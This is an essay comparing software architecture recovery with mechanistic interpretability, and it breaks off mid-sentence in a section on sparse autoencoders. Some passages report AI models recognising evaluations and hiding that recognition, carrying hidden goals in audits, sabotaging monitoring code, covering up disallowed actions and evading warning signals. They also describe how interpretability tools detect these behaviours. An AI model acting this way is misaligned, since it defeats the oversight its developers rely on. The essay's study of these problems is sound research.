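# What Software Architecture Recovery Teaches Mechanistic Interpretability About Recovering Algorithms

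## What architecture recovery and mechanistic interpretability each try to recover

Software architecture recovery means reconstructing a program's high-level design from its code and other surviving artefacts. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In both cases the researcher starts with a complete low-level record of the system (every line of code, or every number in the network) and wants a much shorter description that a person can follow. Software engineers had a standard vocabulary for this work by 1990. Mechanistic interpretability got its name only in 2020, and its practitioners soon began comparing themselves to software reverse engineers.

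### The design of a program

A small program that reads bank statements and shows a household its spending might have six files. `read_csv` and `read_pdf` load the statements, `rules` sorts each payment into a category such as rent or food, `totals` adds up the categories, and `chart` and `page` draw the result. `page` uses `chart` and `totals`, `totals` uses `rules`, and `rules` uses both readers. An engineer can record this as a dependency graph, with files as nodes and uses as edges. The engineer then groups the files into three components (input, analysis, display) and notes that display relies on analysis and analysis on input, never the other way round. A program this small hardly needs such a summary, but it becomes necessary when there are six thousand files.

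*The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (Link, Behnamghader and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual product of architecture recovery as a set of clusters of source files. According to *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026), the most common automatic methods build a graph of the program's units and group related ones, much as the engineer did.

The definitions of reverse engineering and design recovery come from a 1990 taxonomy by Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* repeats them. Reverse engineering means analysing a system to identify its components and their relations, and to represent it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Design recovery is the part of reverse engineering that adds "domain knowledge, external information,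 and deduction or fuzzy reasoning" to observations of the system. Calling the middle component "analysis" was already a small act of design recovery, because the dependency graph contains nothing about money.

Some of the design cannot be recovered from code at all. Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, model an architecture as elements, form and rationale, and code records rationale poorly. Link and colleagues add that developers may never have implemented some of their main decisions, and that the code may embody others that nobody consciously made.

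The implemented design also diverges from the intended one over time. *Warnings* (2022) describes architecture erosion as the result of direct violations of the intended architecture. Architecture drift results from extensive changes that don't violate the intended architecture but introduce decisions it did not include. The household program would erode if someone made `read_csv` call `chart` to draw a progress bar, and drift if someone added a seventh file that emails a monthly summary, then an eighth and a ninth.

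*When Good Architecture Goes Bad* (Dalgarno, 2008) describes erosion in Ant, a tool for building Java programs. In October 2001 Ant had three well-separated layers. By February 2004 its middle layer had grown very large and depended on the layer above it. Users may not notice such a change, and *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) warns that a system can perform well even after its internal structure has eroded. So an engineer cannot learn the architecture from the old documents or the program's behaviour, and has to examine the code.

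### The algorithm in a network

A neural network is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations. The network below takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The weights are the multipliers: 1 on each input, 1 from h₁ to the output, and −2 from h₂ to the output. Training sets them and the constant −1, and they stay fixed afterwards. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change with the input. None of these numbers is labelled "exactly one", but a reader can use them to build a small mechanistic explanation of how the network detects that case. The unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ is 1 only when both are on. When both are on, the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

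It is also a testable one. Ablation means replacing a unit's signal with zero, an average, or a value from another input, to see what changes. Here is what happens to the output after an ablation of h₂, whose average over the four possible inputs is 0.25:

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Normal output | Output with h₂ set to zero | Output with h₂ set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
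| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Even in this network, the effect of replacing h₂ depends on the replacement value. Setting h₂ to zero makes only one answer wrong, the one that depends on h₂ according to the explanation. Using the value of h₂ from the input 1, 0 has the same effect, because that value is also zero. Using the average changes all four answers and gives numbers that the intact network never produces.

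Language models are mostly transformers, which are far larger arrangements of similar arithmetic. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Its distinctive part is the attention head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat a head as a device for moving information from one token's stream to another's. Its output at position i is

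W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j. The attention pattern Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i takes from position j. The weight matrices W_V and W_O set what the head copies and how it adds the copy to the destination. Where the information comes from and what information moves are therefore separate questions, and a researcher can study them one at a time.

Attention heads combine to implement algorithms. Given the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier A. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which fits the idea that one head has to compute something that a later head uses.

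Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's units and connections that carries out a given behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) splits the work into two phases, finding the circuit and then identifying the algorithm it runs. The circuit in the small network above was the whole network, so only the second phase remained, but finding the circuit in a large model is a research problem in itself.

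### Where the comparison with reverse engineering came from

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah compared neural networks to code in 2015, drawing on functional programming, a style that builds programs by composing functions. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles on vision models. The name distinguished the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected an output but don't examine the network's internals.

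The comparison took its familiar form in 2021, when Elhage and colleagues wrote that they wanted to reverse engineer a transformer's computations much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary into readable source code. (A binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code.) Nelson Elhage also compared the project to working on a large unknown binary without its source on the blog Made of Bugs. The group limited that first paper to models with at most two layers and only attention blocks. GPT-3 had 96 layers and also contained MLP blocks, which the group had found much harder to understand.

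Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its table of parallels matches a network's parameters to a program's binary, the network architecture to the processor that runs the program, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or "feature direction" to a variable. A feature is, roughly, a meaningful property of the input, such as the presence of a curve in an image, that the network encodes as a direction in activation space.

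Olah argues that programmers can understand a large program because its code is a finite description of its behaviour. They couldn't do it by listing inputs and outputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. People who reverse engineer binaries have no variable names, so they must divide the memory into pieces and work out what each piece represents. Researchers must do the same with a network's activations, which is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah concludes that finding interpretable variables is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

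Olah also argues that modules help people understand a program but are not what makes understanding possible. In Olah's view, a program written as one giant function is hard to read, but one whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables is "terrifying". Architecture recovery can focus almost entirely on modules because the files, functions and variables are already given in the source code. This explanation is an inference from the two literatures, not a point Olah makes, but it means that architecture recovery may have least to offer on finding meaningful variables, the problem Olah puts first.

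### Decompiling versus recovering a design

A decompiler takes a binary and returns source code, statement by statement. *Faultless* (2026) calls this very difficult, because compilation discards information and transforms the code in sophisticated ways. Language models now do some of this work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of source code recovery, reports that they infer plausible function names and write readable code, but that this code can behave subtly differently from the original.

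Architecture recovery usually starts where decompiling ends. A decompiler for the household program would return every line of `totals`, perhaps with a variable called `v7` in place of `rent_total`. Architecture recovery would return the fact that analysis relies on input and deliberately drop nearly everything else. A decompiled program should behave exactly like the original, but a recovered architecture can't be held to that standard because it does not run. Sas and colleagues also point out that code does not determine a unique architecture.

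Interpretability researchers mostly talk about decompiling networks, but some have done it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra, each translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into a Python program. They could analyse the weights but could not run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both matched its average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games. However, Astra had written the network's weights directly as a program, without any training. The network's decision units used weights of 200 to 1,000, so they always switched fully on or fully off. The agents also had the game's rules and source code. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes reading weights under such conditions as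 closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

Algorithms are harder to recover from trained networks. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes a gap between a transformer's continuous, high-dimensional arithmetic and the discrete steps of an algorithm. It closes this gap with a modified transformer, the "Discrete Transformer", whose computation gradually becomes fully discrete during training, so that researchers can extract an executable program at the end.

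A typical circuit study of an ordinary model picks one behaviour, finds the units responsible and explains those, which is neither decompiling nor architecture recovery. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that most current work covers only fragments of the full reverse-engineering goal. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains Nanda's notes on a call with Itay Yona, a professional reverse engineer. Nanda was surprised to hear that reverse engineers rarely aim to decompile a whole program and instead look for the part that matters.

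Mechanistic interpretability researchers still want an architecture. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls for small parts of the computation that a researcher can understand in isolation, and whose explanations add up to an understanding of the whole network. A software architect could set the same goal for a program.

### What code has that weights lack

Neural networks are usually compared to binaries, but architecture recovery mostly works on source code, which contains much more information than a binary. The table therefore lists source code and binaries separately.

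| | Source code | Compiled binary | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An author wrote it | A compiler translated it from source | Training adjusted its numbers |
| Names and comments | Usually plentiful | Mostly gone | Never existed |
| Declared modules | Files, folders, packages | Mostly gone | Layers and heads, but no declared roles |
| Form of the input inside the system | Documented or readable | Usually a standard format | Researchers must discover it |
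| Intended internal design | Often exists, perhaps out of date | Existed for the source | None |
| Effect of overwriting one part's output | Often an error or a crash | Often an error or a crash | The network still returns an answer |

The folders in which developers organize source files can reveal much of a system's architecture. In *What Carries Architectural Signal?*, Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) assigned source files to architectural modules in ten Java, C and C++ systems, given the correct module for a small share of the files. A simple rule based on directories reached a median accuracy of 89 to 100% on each system. Jabeen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the reference architectures themselves follow the folders. A transformer's layers and heads don't offer similar guidance, because engineers arrange them for efficient computation. Elhage and colleagues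 expect the most efficient form of a model to differ from the most understandable one.

Nanda's notes describe the form of the input as the "big disanalogy". Software handles images in standard ways, so a reverse engineer who spots an unusual run of floating-point multiplication near the image-handling code can guess that it is decompression. Finding how a network represents anything takes a lot of work. Reverse engineers also ask what the programmer was probably thinking, but no programmer planned how a trained network would work internally. Drift and erosion, which are departures from an intended design, therefore have no obvious counterpart in a network.

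Networks have one large advantage, which is that a researcher can easily set any activation to an exact value and run the rest of the network as before. Saphra and Wiegreffe contrast this with the human brain, which doesn't allow such rigorous intervention. Programs fall between the two. An engineer can pause a program in a debugger and change a value, but a function that expects a list of payments and receives the number 0.25 will probably fail. The network with two inputs ran on 0.25 without an error, although its answers then had to be interpreted carefully.

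### Does the analogy help or mislead?

The analogy is useful because it makes vague questions more concrete. For example, people do eventually understand compiled operating systems, which gives us some reason to think they could understand a network with billions of parameters. Olah reasonably infers from the analogy that interpretability will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and that nobody should expect a fixed recipe or a short answer. Some trained networks do contain a program. *Weights to Code* cites earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, who extracted programs from recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) and found that the programs accurately matched the networks' behaviour.

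Every binary came from source code, so a reverse engineer who cannot make sense of one still knows that a sensible description exists. Training does not guarantee that a network has such a description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) attributes networks' capabilities to "emergent complexity rather than explicit design", so a tidy program recovered from a network could be partly the researcher's invention. The Breakout result cannot show whether trained networks contain such programs, because a person wrote that network.

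Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have no guarantee that there is an original design to recover. Architecture recovery is probably a better model for this situation than decompiling, because its practitioners have no such guarantee either. A system's documents may be wrong, its code may have structure that nobody deliberately chose, and two competent engineers can group the same files into different components.

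## Deciding what the recovered description is for

When two engineers group the same files differently, nobody can say which grouping is better without knowing what it is for. The purpose also determines how much of the system they have to recover, how much detail to keep, and when they can stop.

### What engineers want from a recovered architecture

The purpose is often maintenance, where someone has to change a system without breaking it. Suppose the household wants its spending program to count groceries and restaurants separately. An engineer has to edit `rules` and wants to know which other files the edit might affect. A dependency graph of whole files is enough for this. `totals` uses `rules`, and `page` uses `totals`, so the engineer can find both by following the edges back from `rules` until they run out, without learning how `read_pdf` works.

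Migration, moving a system to a new platform, requires a different view. If the household wants its charts on a phone while a server keeps doing the analysis, the engineer needs a complete list of everything that passes between analysis and display. One missing item could break the app. The inner workings of the analysis component hardly matter, because that code isn't moving. The engineer may also want a deployment diagram, which shows which machine will run which part. Link and colleagues point out that a recovery could produce such a diagram and no clusters of files.

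Checking code against its design requires fewer facts from the code, but somebody has to supply the design. The check is complete once the engineer has assigned the six files to their three layers, listed every use that crosses a layer boundary, and marked each one as allowed or forbidden. For example, a call from `read_csv` to `chart` would be forbidden.

Some engineers look for "architectural smells", which are design decisions that make a system worse, such as a component that handles too many concerns. To find these, they have to know what each component is about, which a dependency graph doesn't show.

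### Can maintainers use the results?

Link and colleagues tried to work out what maintainers would need from a recovery method, then checked whether three existing methods provided it. They noted that maintenance usually happens in small steps, with several people working on different parts of the system. A maintainer therefore wants to recover the architecture repeatedly and see whether the latest changes are moving it in the right direction, which an accurate picture of one version can't show.

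PKG, the simplest of the three methods, copies the developers' existing packages. ACDC (Algorithm for Comprehension-Driven Clustering) looks for certain patterns in the dependency graph and names each cluster after files in it. ARC (Architectural Recovery using Concerns) combines dependencies with a topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together. A topic such as "path, file, directory, delete" is meant to correspond to something the system has to do.

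Link and colleagues ran these methods on versions of Android and of two Apache data-processing systems, Hadoop and Chukwa. They had eight criteria but didn't measure the last one, accuracy. The results for the other seven were as follows:

| Criterion | PKG | ACDC | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output gives a structure and a reason for it | No reason given | Only if the cluster names mean something | Only if the topics mean something |
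| Recovery finishes in a predictable time | Yes | Crashed on Android | Ran out of memory on Android |
| The user can see why a file is in its cluster | Yes | No | No |
| Small changes to the code have small effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same code always gives the same result | Yes | Yes | No |
| A half-finished change looks half-finished | Yes | Probably, if the change is small | No |
| A change in one place leaves unrelated clusters alone | Yes | Hard to predict | No |

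Link and colleagues changed one letter in a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, and ran ARC again. The new grouping was only 61.4% similar to the old one on MoJoFM, a score based on how many moves and joins turn one grouping into another. Most of this difference probably came from ARC's own randomness, though Link and colleagues took it as evidence that ARC overreacts to tiny changes. Repeated runs on an unchanged version of Chukwa were less than 72% similar on average, and on a second similarity score the one-letter change made about as much difference as running ARC again. The randomness remained despite an attempt to remove it by fixing the random seed. Either way, a maintainer can't tell whether a new grouping reflects last week's work or just another run.

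The topics were also poor. The word "hadoop" appeared in 67 of the 100 topics for Hadoop, and some topics consisted of meaningless two-letter fragments. One of Chukwa's topics came largely from the software licence at the top of the source files, so a component built around it would be a group of files with the same legal notice.

Even the number of topics, which controls how fine-grained ARC's description is, had no obvious right value. ARC's documentation gave no guidance, so Link and colleagues chose 100. Earlier researchers had tuned the number to match an expert's version of the architecture, which a maintainer who needs ARC wouldn't have.

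PKG met every criterion that Link and colleagues tested except the first. It is predictable, but it is a list of folders that the developers could have looked up themselves. Link and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods would support the cycle of recovery and maintenance they had in mind, and proposed building a better method on top of PKG.

This is good evidence about obstacles but rather weak evidence about usefulness, because no maintainers tried to fix anything with the recovered architectures. The criteria rest on a plausible argument about what maintainers need, but someone joining a project might learn a lot from a single recovered architecture, even an unstable one.

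In *Evaluating Explanatory Artefacts of DSAR-Recovered Software Architectures from Industrial Codebases*, Rukmono, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) asked engineering teams at ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines, to judge architecture descriptions recovered from 17 Java repositories there. The descriptions came from a prototype that uses a large language model to perform Deductive Software Architecture Recovery (DSAR), which they had proposed earlier because existing methods often fail to generalise from one system to another. The teams judged the descriptions' content, presentation and usefulness for understanding and maintaining real systems. Their judgements indicated that DSAR helps engineers understand a system, reason about its architecture and discuss it with each other.

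That is encouraging, and a similarity score would not measure this benefit to communication. But the study was qualitative, and engineers can find a description helpful without working faster or making fewer mistakes. This seems especially likely when the description is fluent prose from a language model. A stronger test would give the same maintenance task to engineers with and without the recovered architecture.

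### What researchers want from a recovered mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability has a similar range of purposes, and they differ even more in how much understanding they demand.

An auditor wants to find out whether a model has goals or habits that its developers don't know about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a practice audit in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and then asked teams who didn't know the goal to discover it. Such a team can stop once it has found and confirmed the goal. A developer who wants to show that a model has *no* hidden goal has a much harder task, since any unexplained part of the network might contain one.

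Debugging starts from a known incident. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model may have been confused or may have done it on purpose, and the developers should respond very differently in the two cases. They need strong evidence about this one episode, but they don't need to analyze most of the network.

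Prediction is harder, because the explanation has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than you could learn by reading the prompt. Saying that a unit responds to text about boats doesn't add much if the prompt is about boats. The paper also suggests testing explanations on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

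Finally, some researchers want to understand how networks work, the way biologists want to understand how cells work. This purpose has no natural stopping point, and the main disagreement in the field begins with it.

### The argument over full understanding

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour the team now cared about, in which large models act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning.

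"A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" proposes that researchers choose a "North Star", meaning a worthwhile step towards making advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task on which they can measure progress today. If the North Star is detecting hidden goals in future models, a proxy task might be finding a goal that someone has deliberately trained into a current model. The paper recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only after those fail.

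This approach has an explicit stopping rule. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed period, which Nanda's team aims to keep to two weeks, they have to find an objective task that shows whether they have learned something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or problem. Professional reverse engineers are similarly selective.

Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in testing, but it was much better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. The researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, it seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so they could evaluate it properly. They didn't need to know how the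 network recognises a test, and according to Nanda the ambitious methods were no help.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the original aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, compares the pragmatic approach to debugging with print statements. The programmer prints one value, runs the program, guesses again, and may build up a misleading picture. A proper debugger lets the programmer look inside the running program and often discover several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks this kind of access matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

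The other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from today's. If we don't know why a safety technique works, we don't know when it will stop working. Gao compares using such a technique to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs.

The second argument seems stronger than the first. A debugger greatly helps programmers who never understand the whole program, so the analogy mostly supports having better access to a model's internals. One commenter on Gao's post similarly objected that a vision for debugging would look quite different from a vision of full understanding. The commenter also doubted that full understanding is possible, because a model absorbs far more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up the details for one question at a time doesn't fully solve this, since something elsewhere in the network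 might overturn the answer. If the aim is only to give better answers than the pragmatic methods do, it may not deserve to be called ambitious.

Another commenter replied that the pragmatic methods may have limited potential. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, they may have taught it to avoid triggering the signal while the problem remains. A deeper explanation would help them correct the cause, and might be harder for the model to evade.

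Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace parts of a network with their explanations of those parts and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests. Gao sees this as room for progress and recommends using weaker tests and gradually tightening them. The ambitious aim therefore has a rough stopping rule, which is that the explanations can replace the network, but nobody is close to meeting it.

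In 2022 researchers explained how a language model picks the right name to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit left out the MLP blocks and still had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team gets these circuits by training new models to be easy to interpret, and Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. Barez and colleagues note that this sort of work blurs the line between the two camps, because it makes a practical change to the model in pursuit of the ambitious goal.

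A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. Its interpretability team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now puts more weight on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

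Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone has to find out why. Full understanding may still be possible, but a result in ten years would come too late for the problems Lindsey's team is dealing with.

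The ambitious aim may have become more realistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers had believed. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons' responses have one main job and only 2 to 4% remain mysterious. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it's right, labeling every neuron falls short of explaining what the neurons compute together, much as a list of well-named functions falls short of describing an architecture.

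Barez and colleagues say that the choice between pragmatic and ambitious methods depends on the research objective, the resources available and how much uncertainty people can tolerate. That advice is sensible for someone investigating one incident, but less helpful for someone who has to certify that a model is safe, because the pragmatic methods aren't designed to provide that assurance and the ambitious ones can't provide it yet.

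### Tests against simpler methods

The pragmatic camp's demand for practical tests has at least led to some. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. In the first half of the year, the team mainly measured how well the features reconstructed the activations, and Nanda doubts the team learned much from this. It then began comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on actual tasks.

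When researchers already had a particular concept they wanted to detect or manipulate, sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour). But sparse autoencoders were very good at suggesting ideas when researchers didn't know what to look for.

PKG's results fit the same pattern, although neither Nanda nor Link makes the comparison. Simply listing the packages was the most reliable way to track changes to a structure the developers had already named, but it didn't help explain that structure. In both fields, a sophisticated recovery method is easiest to justify when people don't yet know what they are looking for.

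*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes a similar comparison with individual neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models based on what made them fire and what they added to the output. Neither method needed labelled examples or further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models' behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

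So a developer who has labelled examples of the harm should probably train a classifier. The neurons are more useful when there are no labels, or when the developer wants to know what has changed inside a model. Shone and Dunlap used them to study "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who only checked that the model failed a test of that knowledge could easily miss this.

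*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of auditing. The tool consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate, in the hope that the descriptions will be informative.

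They gave this tool to AI agents tasked with investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. The agents did better than baselines without it and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

An auditor can get all this without recovering a circuit, because the tool describes what an activation contains, not how the network computed it. The descriptions could also be wrong, since training doesn't directly require them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods. An unreliable description can still be useful to an auditor who needs a lead to follow up.

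## Extracting the facts and choosing the units

Recovery starts with a list of the system's parts and the connections between them. For software, a tool can usually extract this list from the source code, though different tools produce surprisingly different lists. For a neural network, researchers must first decide what counts as a part, and they still disagree about that.

### Building a dependency graph

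To build a dependency graph, a tool scans the code for relations such as "a function in `totals` calls a function in `rules`" and adds an edge for each one. *Case study on which relations to use for clustering-based software architecture recovery* (Stavropoulou, Grigoriou and Kontogiannis, 2017) classes a relation as easy to extract if a simple text search can find it. Hard relations require a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of the code, and a linker, which matches each name to its definition. These tools may not exist for an obsolete language, and the parsed form of a large system can be a thousand times the size of its source code.

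Stavropoulou and colleagues recovered architectures using each of the 8,192 possible combinations of thirteen relations. They found one small set of easily extracted relations for procedural programs, and another for object-oriented ones, that gave nearly the same architecture as all thirteen. But they used the architecture from all thirteen as their standard for comparison, and checked it against independently established architectures for only five systems. The study is therefore good evidence that easily extracted facts can replace ones that are harder to extract, but weaker evidence that either kind leads to the right architecture.

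### Include and symbol dependencies

A C file can start with an "include" line that names another file, usually a header, which is a short file listing functions whose code is elsewhere. An include dependency records that one file names another in this way, while a symbol dependency records that one file actually uses a function or variable from another.

If the household program were in C, `totals.c` would include `rules.h` to use the functions in `rules.c`. The include graph would link `totals.c` to `rules.h` but not to `rules.c`, where the functions are defined. If `totals.c` also included `chart.h` without using it, the graph would still link the two.

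Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, tested how much this matters by extracting both kinds of link from five systems. The last column below counts transitive links, which join A to C whenever A uses B and B uses C.

| System | Lines of code | Files | Include links | Symbol links | Transitive symbol links |
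|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 10 million | 18,698 | 1,183,799 | 297,530 | Ran out of memory |
| ITK (image analysis) | 1 million | 7,310 | 169,017 | 30,784 | 19,281,510 |
| Bash (Unix shell) | 115,000 | 373 | 2,512 | 2,481 | 26,225 |
| Hadoop (data processing) | 87,000 | 591 | 1,656 | 3,101 | 79,631 |
| ArchStudio (design tool) | 55,000 | 604 | 866 | 1,697 | 10,095 |

The include and symbol data for Bash have almost identical totals but very different links. The include data has only 4 links between non-header files, while the symbol data has 1,035. Chromium has the opposite problem of too many include links, partly because including one header also brings in everything that header includes.

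Lutellier and colleagues then ran nine variants of six recovery techniques and compared the results with architectures that the systems' developers had certified. Six of the variants group files by their dependencies, and the other three use the words in the code. Switching from include to symbol dependencies raised the score on a2a, a measure of similarity to the certified architecture, by 9 percentage points on average. For ArchStudio, the share of certified components that ACDC matched by more than half rose from 9% to 56%.

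Results on the other similarity scores were less clear. The improvement on MoJoFM was not statistically significant, and for Bash most techniques had higher MoJoFM scores with the include data. The a2a score also penalises files missing from the recovered architecture, and include graphs often leave files out, so part of the 9-point gain may come from having more files in the graph rather than from grouping them better.

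The highest-scoring technique also often changed when the input changed. If a researcher tests two grouping methods on different dependency data, any difference in their scores may come from the data rather than the methods.

### Indirect links, dynamic binding and modules

Transitive links were useful to the engineer who wanted to know what a change to `rules` might affect, but they are usually bad for grouping because they connect nearly everything. In the household program, `page` would have a link to every other file, which would make the layers harder to see. In the experiment, using direct links gave MoJoFM scores 4.9 points higher on average, and none of the techniques could process ITK's 19 million transitive links.

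Dynamic binding is harder to handle because the code doesn't determine which function will run. Suppose `rules` calls `load` on a statement object, and the program chooses the CSV or PDF version at run time, depending on the file. A tool can ignore this call, link it only to the shared interface that defines `load`, or link it to every version that might run. Ignoring such calls scored 6 points lower on a2a than linking to the interface and 11 points lower than linking to every version. Linking to the interface tended to work better for the two Java systems, and linking to every version for the two C++ systems. Two systems per language are too few to establish a rule about programming languages.

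For Chromium and ITK, Lutellier and colleagues could also use modules, which are groups of files that the developers had declared in their build instructions. Using modules raised a2a by 7.5 points over the best file-level data and cut the running time from hours to seconds. Some of the gain in a2a is circular, because Chromium's certified architecture also began as a grouping of modules. A Chromium developer had said that most of ACDC's clusters made no sense and suggested starting from the modules instead. The resulting grouping was then corrected by hand over hundreds of hours.

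Accurate extraction also takes effort. The symbol links for C and C++ came from compiling each program with a particular set of tools. Lutellier and colleagues left out the versions of Linux and Mozilla used in an earlier comparison because making them compatible would have taken too much manual work.

Reverse engineers who work on binaries can't rely on source code or declared modules, but they have excellent tools. In a comment on Nanda's notes, Florian Magin, who had worked on automated reverse engineering for three years, pointed out that modern practice rests on decades of automated analysis research. Programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja can spend hours on a large binary before a person looks at it. They graph how control and data move through it and produce something closer to readable C code. Magin thought interpretability researchers could learn more from this automation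 than from the manual work that follows, though he admitted a personal bias towards automation.

Reverse engineers have been found to look only at the parts that matter, but they can be this selective because software already comes divided into usable parts.

### Why neurons and attention heads are not enough

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as first decomposing it into parts, then describing the parts and checking the descriptions. Neurons, heads and layers are the obvious parts because the network's design already specifies them, but neurons and heads often do several unrelated jobs, and some representations appear to spread over several layers.

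The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving features overlapping directions, which causes little interference if only a few features are active at once. If this explanation is right, there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

Researchers have nevertheless started using neurons as units again. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. This fits Cammarata's claim that neurons are cleaner than most researchers had believed. However, sparsity concerns how few units an explanation needs, and some of those neurons could still serve several functions.

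### Learning units from activations

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector h, computes a longer list of numbers z that are mostly zero, and rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(W_in · h + b), h ≈ D · z

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. In the standard version, training minimises

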